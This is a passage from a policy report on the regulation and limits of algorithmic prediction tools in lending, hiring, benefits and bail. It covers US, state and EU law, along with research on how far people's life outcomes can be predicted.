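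Title VII already forbids the crudest way an employer could do something similar in response to a lawsuit, which is to lower a screening tool's cutoff for applicants of one race or sex. Opponents of the CFPB's change also objected that the bureau had given no examples of lenders balancing their books by race. They argued that loans differ from promotions because approving one applicant doesn't require refusing another.

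The danger is much smaller when a company chooses between two equally accurate models before it has scored anyone. Even the majority in *Ricci* allowed employers to consider fairness to every group while designing a test. The Office of Legal Counsel's memo takes the stricter view that a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Yet under the memo's own third step, an employer is still liable for refusing a less harmful alternative. Employers could therefore be accused of racial balancing if they look for an alternative and of disparate impact if they don't. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo complicates decisions about whether to keep testing at all.

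The FTC also objects that regulators often guess race from surnames and addresses. The criticism is fair, but these guesses can hide a real disparity as easily as they can suggest a false one, which is a reason to collect better data.

The best evidence on whether the old rule changed what lenders did is indirect. The CFPB expects lenders to save money on "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate impact and on evaluating alternatives, so they must have been doing some of this work. The bureau had no data to estimate the savings, and it accepted that the change might reduce legal protection and affect some people's access to credit. One commenter expected banks to keep their testing programmes because states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

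In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts 2.5 million dollars over claims that it had failed to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. The model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing, but it had to set up regular fair lending tests, which the federal government had just stopped asking for.

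### What the states require

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), it still gives individuals rights when a tool "materially influences" an important decision. Companies must disclose the tool, explain a bad outcome, let people correct their data and offer meaningful human review.

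These rights will help someone whose bank has recorded a payment as missed when she made it. They will do little for a group of women whose files are accurate but who are disadvantaged by a poor choice of the model's target, because none of them will see the others' results. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. There is therefore no evidence yet of any effect on behaviour.

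Since July 2026, Connecticut's privacy law has let residents opt out of profiling used for automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. If such profiling has already counted against them, they can, where feasible, question the result, ask for the reason and see the data. For housing decisions, they can also correct the data and have the decision reconsidered. It is too early to know how many people will use these rights.

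California has gone further on employment. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have stated that the state's discrimination law covers automated hiring systems and have required employers to keep the related records for four years. Courts can also consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias. Failing to test weakens an employer's position, so employers have a reason to test even without an order to do so. The record-keeping requirement may prove just as useful, because a rejected applicant can't show a pattern if the employer has deleted the scores.

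A second set of California rules, under the state's privacy law, will apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Businesses that let software replace or substantially replace human judgement in lending, housing, hiring and similar decisions will have to give notice and explain how the tool was used. They must also let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the result. Nobody has yet measured whether either set of rules has changed how California companies choose their tools.

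### New York City's missing audits

New York City has a law specifically about hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool to replace or substantially assist human judgement have needed an independent bias audit from the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, much like the first step of a disparate impact claim. Employers do not have to reach any particular ratio between these rates, and the audit need not cover age or disability.

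Few employers seem to have complied. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules let an employer decide for itself that its software doesn't count, for instance because recruiters give other factors more weight.

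The state comptroller's December 2025 audit examined how the city enforced the law. The responsible department, Consumer and Worker Protection, acted mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the department. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

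A rough calculation suggests why employers might risk using an unaudited tool. Fines are up to 500 dollars for a first violation and up to 1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool on 250 days could cost about 374,000 dollars. If an audit costs 20,000, an employer that cares only about money will pay for it when the chance of a full fine is above roughly 5%. There were two complaints in two years, so the real chance was probably far lower. Inspections would help more than larger fines, because applicants who never learn about a tool cannot complain about it.

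### Europe's postponed duties and an older right

The European Union's AI Act classes most of the tools this report covers as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Vendors will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the tool so that people can oversee it. Deployers will have to assign competent reviewers and tell people that a tool is involved. Public bodies, and companies that score people for credit or for life and health insurance, must assess a tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

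These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the date to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. The delay means we cannot yet see how the most detailed law on these tools affects behaviour. Its fines would also go to governments rather than to people harmed by AI. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to help those people claim damages, but withdrew them in 2025.

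An older protection, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but even then people can usually contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

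In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the agency would not reveal how it had weighted the data. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision, a defence that credit agencies had been able to use for years. Had the court accepted it, the applicant would have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency had not refused the loan.

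In February 2025, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about ten euros a month. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An American like Eric Loomis had no comparable way to see the weights behind his score.

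Some evidence suggests that the law changes deployers' behaviour. SCHUFA has since introduced a score with twelve criteria that consumers can look up, though public pressure may have mattered as much as the ruling. The Dutch benefits office abandoned its risk model because it broke privacy law. But a lender can still avoid Article 22 by having an employee give a score real consideration. Reviewers often defer to a score, so a court would need to look at how many scores they overrule, and on what grounds.

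### Do the rules deter useful tools?

Companies object that such laws make good tools too expensive to use. Many technology firms warned that Colorado's first law would drive them out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Even the law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive", CBS News (2026) reported. The CFPB fears that disparate impact burdens AI developers and discourages models that could bring credit to more people. In *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, America's Credit Unions expects the change to avoid chilling "innovative, inclusive credit programs".

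The objection is more convincing for small deployers. If an audit costs 20,000 dollars, an employer that screens 100,000 applicants pays 20 cents per applicant, while one that screens 200 pays 100 dollars and may go back to reading résumés. That would be a loss if the tool was better than the recruiter, as the placement algorithm was better than the colleges' old test, but applicants would lose nothing if the tool was no better than chance.

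There is no evidence on how large this effect is. Colorado's first law never came into force, so nobody could see whether companies would leave. In New York City, too few employers complied to show how compliance affects the use of tools. Sharing the cost would meet part of the objection. New York City's rules already let employers that use the same tool rely on one shared audit if they contribute their own data, although pooled results can miss a disparity that exists at only one employer.

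## When should a tool not be trusted with a consequential decision?

Most of these laws accept that organisations will use prediction tools and regulate only how they use them. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to the tools themselves. It argues that the public should presume such a tool illegitimate until its developer or deployer justifies it.

The criticism applies to predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A college does this if it uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predicted grades. It is not doing this if it admits everyone above a fixed test score or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers. Robodebt falls outside the definition because it involved no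 machine learning. Most predictive policing is also excluded because it ranks places rather than people.

### Seven objections

Wang and colleagues drew their objections from past controversies:

- **Intervention:** A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and the decision can change the outcome. Higher bail, set because of a high risk score, can itself make reoffending more likely.
- **Target:** The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for what the deployer cares about, as re-arrest is for crime.
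- **Distribution shift:** The people a tool scores may differ from those it learned from. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so it overstates the danger.
- **Limits to prediction:** Much of what happens to people can't be accurately predicted by anyone.
- **Disparate performance:** When base rates differ between groups, no adjustment to the algorithm can equalise every kind of error.
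- **Contestability:** Proper explanations and appeals take up the staff time that the tool was supposed to save.
- **Goodhart's law:** People adapt to a measure once decisions depend on it. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed at a younger age, and so a reason to neglect them.

To test these objections, Wang and colleagues read 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible cases of predictive optimization, and picked eight with serious consequences and enough documentation. The eight included COMPAS, the Pittsburgh-area child protection tool, the hospital tool that predicted cost, Upstart's lending model and Facebook's system for predicting suicide. The researchers found some evidence for every objection in every case, but only 22 of the 56 combinations of tool and objection had concrete evidence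 about the tool itself. The other 34, including all seven for a life insurance product called Velogica, rested on research into similar tools or on the researchers' own reasoning. The researchers attributed this largely to secretive developers and a lack of research.

The exercise shows that the flaws are common but not how large they are, and it counts a small flaw the same as a ruinous one. Only some of the flaws can be fixed. A mistaken intervention rules a tool out, because even a perfect forecast is useless if the deployer's response does no good. A bad target also rules it out, unless the deployer has recorded a better one, as the hospital had. A tool whose decisions nobody can contest shouldn't be in use either, but a deployer can fix that by paying for explanations and appeals.

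The remaining four problems are matters of degree. A county can check a tool against its own records before relying on it, and gaming is a small problem when the inputs are age and past convictions. Unequal error rates are as much a problem with judges as with software, so they aren't a reason to distrust only the software. The limits to prediction matter more when a decision needs more certainty.

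### How far can anyone predict a life?

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), in which 160 teams barely beat a model with four inputs chosen by an expert. The Challenge used a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, which surveyed their families at the birth and when the child was one, three, five and nine. The teams received nearly 13,000 facts about each family up to age nine, plus the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict six outcomes for families whose results the organisers had held back: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had experienced eviction, material hardship, a layoff or job training.

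The organisers scored the teams by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. The best R² was 0.19 for grades, about 0.2 for hardship, and close to zero for the other four outcomes. For grades, this means the winning model's typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method, so different methods tended to fail on the same families.

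To check whether six outcomes had been an unlucky choice, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The models did best mostly on outcomes that change slowly or predictably, such as height, weight and the parents' marriage. For the median outcome, the chosen model improved R² by only 0.01 over a model with a single input.

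These results don't transfer directly to courts and banks. Cantrell and colleagues point out that the study's predictions were made six years ahead, while tools in public services often predict only weeks or months ahead and are trained on data from many more people. But those tools usually have less information about each person, and conditions may have changed since their training data were collected.

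A model can also have a low R² and still rank people usefully. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenants will be evicted. A model flags 100 tenants, 20 of whom will be evicted, and the other 30 evictions occur among the 900 it does not flag. Its R² is only about 0.05, yet a flagged tenant is six times as likely to be evicted as an unflagged one. A charity could reasonably use the model to decide whom to phone, but a landlord who used it to refuse tenants would turn away 80 people who would have kept their homes.

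### Why do lives resist prediction?

In a brief from Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, the sociologist Sara McLanahan said that either luck plays a major role or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for an answer by interviewing 40 of the families. They divide a model's error into two parts:

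expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical recorded data. Learning error is the squared gap between the model's estimate and the true average outcome for those people. Suppose two children have identical records and later earn grades of 2.0 and 4.0. The best possible prediction for both is 3.0, which leaves an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts 3.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, and better software can remove only the extra 0.25.

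The interviews show where the rest of the error comes from. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but got 1.75, because he spent the term that counted attending online school from the basement and playing video games. Bella's father died after the last survey the models could use. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which no survey had recorded. The researchers deliberately chose many children whose outcomes the best model had predicted badly, so the stories illustrate causes of error but don't show how common each one is. People are also good at finding reasons for what has already happened. But data collected at age nine can't include a later event like Bella's father's death, however many questions are on the survey.

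### Have newer models done better?

The best recent comparison is *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026). It reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams could use government records on the whole population, which gave them about four million people to learn from.

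The best model using those records was an ensemble of decision trees, an established method. It found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked out did have one. A language model and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.57 on a measure that combines the two percentages, slightly below the ensemble's 0.59. Adding data beyond about 100,000 people hardly improved the predictions. A much smaller survey produced better predictions, largely because it asked people whether they intended to have children.

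Sivak and colleagues also simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy, and found that even a model that knew everyone's intentions would score only about 0.88 to 0.96 on the population data. That is still well above 0.59, so better data or methods may be able to raise the score a lot, though chance in people's jobs and relationships probably accounts for some of the gap.

The teams submitted these models in 2024, and language models have improved a lot since. Researchers now write life histories out as text so that a language model can apply general knowledge from its pretraining to them. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) does this with survey data and a 24-billion-parameter model, and *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) does it to predict house moves. Cantrell and colleagues did not test such methods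 and say that how well they would perform is an open question. With the same data, a stronger model can reduce only the learning error. Further improvement would require more information about people, and so more surveillance or more questions, and that information still couldn't include events that haven't happened.

### Knowing who is at risk, or knowing what helps

Suppose a city can give rent grants to 100 tenants. One group has an 80% risk of eviction, which a grant lowers to 75%, because most of these tenants have lost their jobs and can't pay next month's rent either. Another group has a 40% risk, which a grant lowers to 10%. If the city uses a tool that ranks tenants by risk, the grants go to the first group and prevent five evictions, even if the risk scores are perfectly accurate. Giving them to the second group would prevent 30.

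*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* defines Y(0) as what happens to a person without help and Y(1) as what happens with it. Most tools estimate Y(0), but the benefit of helping is Y(1) − Y(0), which is harder to estimate because nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same person. One of the paper's examples is a US programme that requires people to attend job services if a model predicts they will be unemployed for a long time. A 2003 study found that the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

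Predicting who is at risk can be enough to decide who gets help if the help works for nearly everyone at risk. This may be true of Los Angeles County's attempt to find people about to become homeless and give them money, if the payments are large enough. A city may also choose to help the people at greatest risk because they are the worst off, even if others would gain more. That choice is morally defensible, but the city should make it openly and not leave it to a vendor's ranking.

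A deployer might also do more good by helping more people than by choosing them better. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two. Let α be the share of people a programme can help, and let r² be the share of the variation in benefits that its model explains. In his simplest model, the value of a small increase in α, relative to an equal increase in r, is

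prediction-access ratio = r / α

Suppose a school district tutors 500 of its 10,000 students, so α is 0.05, and its model explains 4% of the variation in how much students gain, so r is 0.2. The ratio of r to α is 4. The district could spend another 100,000 dollars on 100 more tutoring places, which would raise α by 0.01 and do as much good as raising r by 0.04. Or it could spend the money on a survey that raises r by 0.02. The extra places would do about twice as much good. If the district already tutored 40% of students, the ratio would be only 0.5, and the survey would look much better.

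Perdomo limits the result to programmes that benefit most of the people they reach and whose costs the planner knows, so it does not apply to bail, where widening access would mean jailing more people.

### How dangerous must someone be?

Detention needs far more certainty than tutoring does. Stevenson and Mayson's survey, which made people choose between jail and being the victim of a crime, tries to measure how much. The answers put both harms on one scale. If detention prevents a crime with probability p, it does more good than harm only when

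p > (harm of the detention) / (harm of the crime)

If people think a month in jail is half as bad as a serious assault, a court should detain someone for a month only if that has more than a 50% chance of preventing such an assault. If they would rather be robbed than spend a month in jail, the detention isn't justified even if it would certainly prevent a robbery. Stevenson and Mayson count the defendant's suffering in full because the law presumes that he is innocent. They therefore conclude that no existing tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to detain.

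The scores also cover a longer period than the detention. Suppose a defendant has a 40% chance of arrest for a violent offence within two years. If that risk is spread evenly, a month in jail lowers that chance by less than 2 percentage points.

People answering a survey may misjudge what jail or an assault is like, and the comparison leaves out the fear that crime causes among people who are not its victims. Many crimes also never lead to an arrest. These problems would have to be very large to close the gap between 2% and 50%. The argument applies equally when a judge estimates the risk herself, so it is a case against detaining people for their predicted risk, not only against the software.

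### What happens if the answer is no?

The strongest objection to a presumption against tools is that someone still has to decide if the tool is rejected. Wang and colleagues ask whether a tool meets its developer's claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but a tool can fall short of those claims and still do better than the judge or caseworker it would assist. When Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, applications went back to caseworkers whose bias the city had already measured. Delay also harms people. If a bail model would prevent 1,000 needless detentions a year in New York, as Ludwig and colleagues assumed, spending two years collecting proof would mean 2,000 needless detentions.

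One reply is that such gains are mostly simulated, and hospitals that trusted Epic's figures for its sepsis model learned late how little sepsis it detected. A more constructive reply is that an organisation can replace a bad human decision with something other than a prediction. Courts can send defendants reminders of their hearings. A college with too many qualified applicants can choose among them by lottery, acknowledging that nobody can tell who will do best. Wang and colleagues accept that a lottery would be unsuitable for setting bail.

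Simple categories are another option. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities put groups such as health workers and the elderly first, rather than ranking people by an individual risk score. Age is a good predictor of death from the disease, so the rules still used prediction, but people could see when their turn would come and argue about whether the order was fair. However, Wang and colleagues cite work by Johnson and Zhang, who found that officials rarely test whether such categories achieve their purpose and that well-organised groups can lobby to be included.

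Wang and colleagues also accept that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm. Their presumption is therefore more moderate than it sounds, since a deployer can overcome it by showing that the present system is worse.

### Four positions

**Prohibition.** The best reason for a ban is that some decisions require more certainty about a person's future than anyone can have. Detaining people before trial because of their predicted risk is the clearest candidate. Banning only the software would achieve little there, because judges would keep making the same predictions without it.

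**The burden of proof should fall on the deployer.** The deployer chose the tool, benefits from it and holds the data, while a person like Joan sees only their own refusal. Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for developers and would stop those who can't answer them satisfactorily from going ahead. They would demand more when the consequences are severe, when people can't go elsewhere, and when the tool imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. The weakness is that somebody has to judge the answers, and if a regulator has no staff to do that, vendors will learn to treat the questions as a formality.

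**Tools used only to offer help.** Restricting a tool to this use is a sensible default, but it protects people less than it seems to. A weak prediction may be good enough for offering tutoring, because a mistaken offer does a student almost no harm. The hospital tool was also used only to offer help, yet it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected. Help can turn into supervision, too. Some US courts use risk scores to assign "supervised release", which may mean a counsellor in one county and an electronic monitor in another.

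A randomised trial before adoption measures what happens to people when officials are given the tool, including whether officials ignore it and whether the intervention works. The trials in college placement and child protection found benefits that accuracy figures could not have established. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, data-guided advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points, but the trial tested the advice and the predictions together.

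Trials are slow and need many people, and a result from one place may not hold in another. A court would need about 20,000 defendants in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in failures on bail from 15% to 14%. A large city could manage that, but a rural county would have to pool its cases with other counties or rely on a trial from somewhere else and check its own results afterwards.
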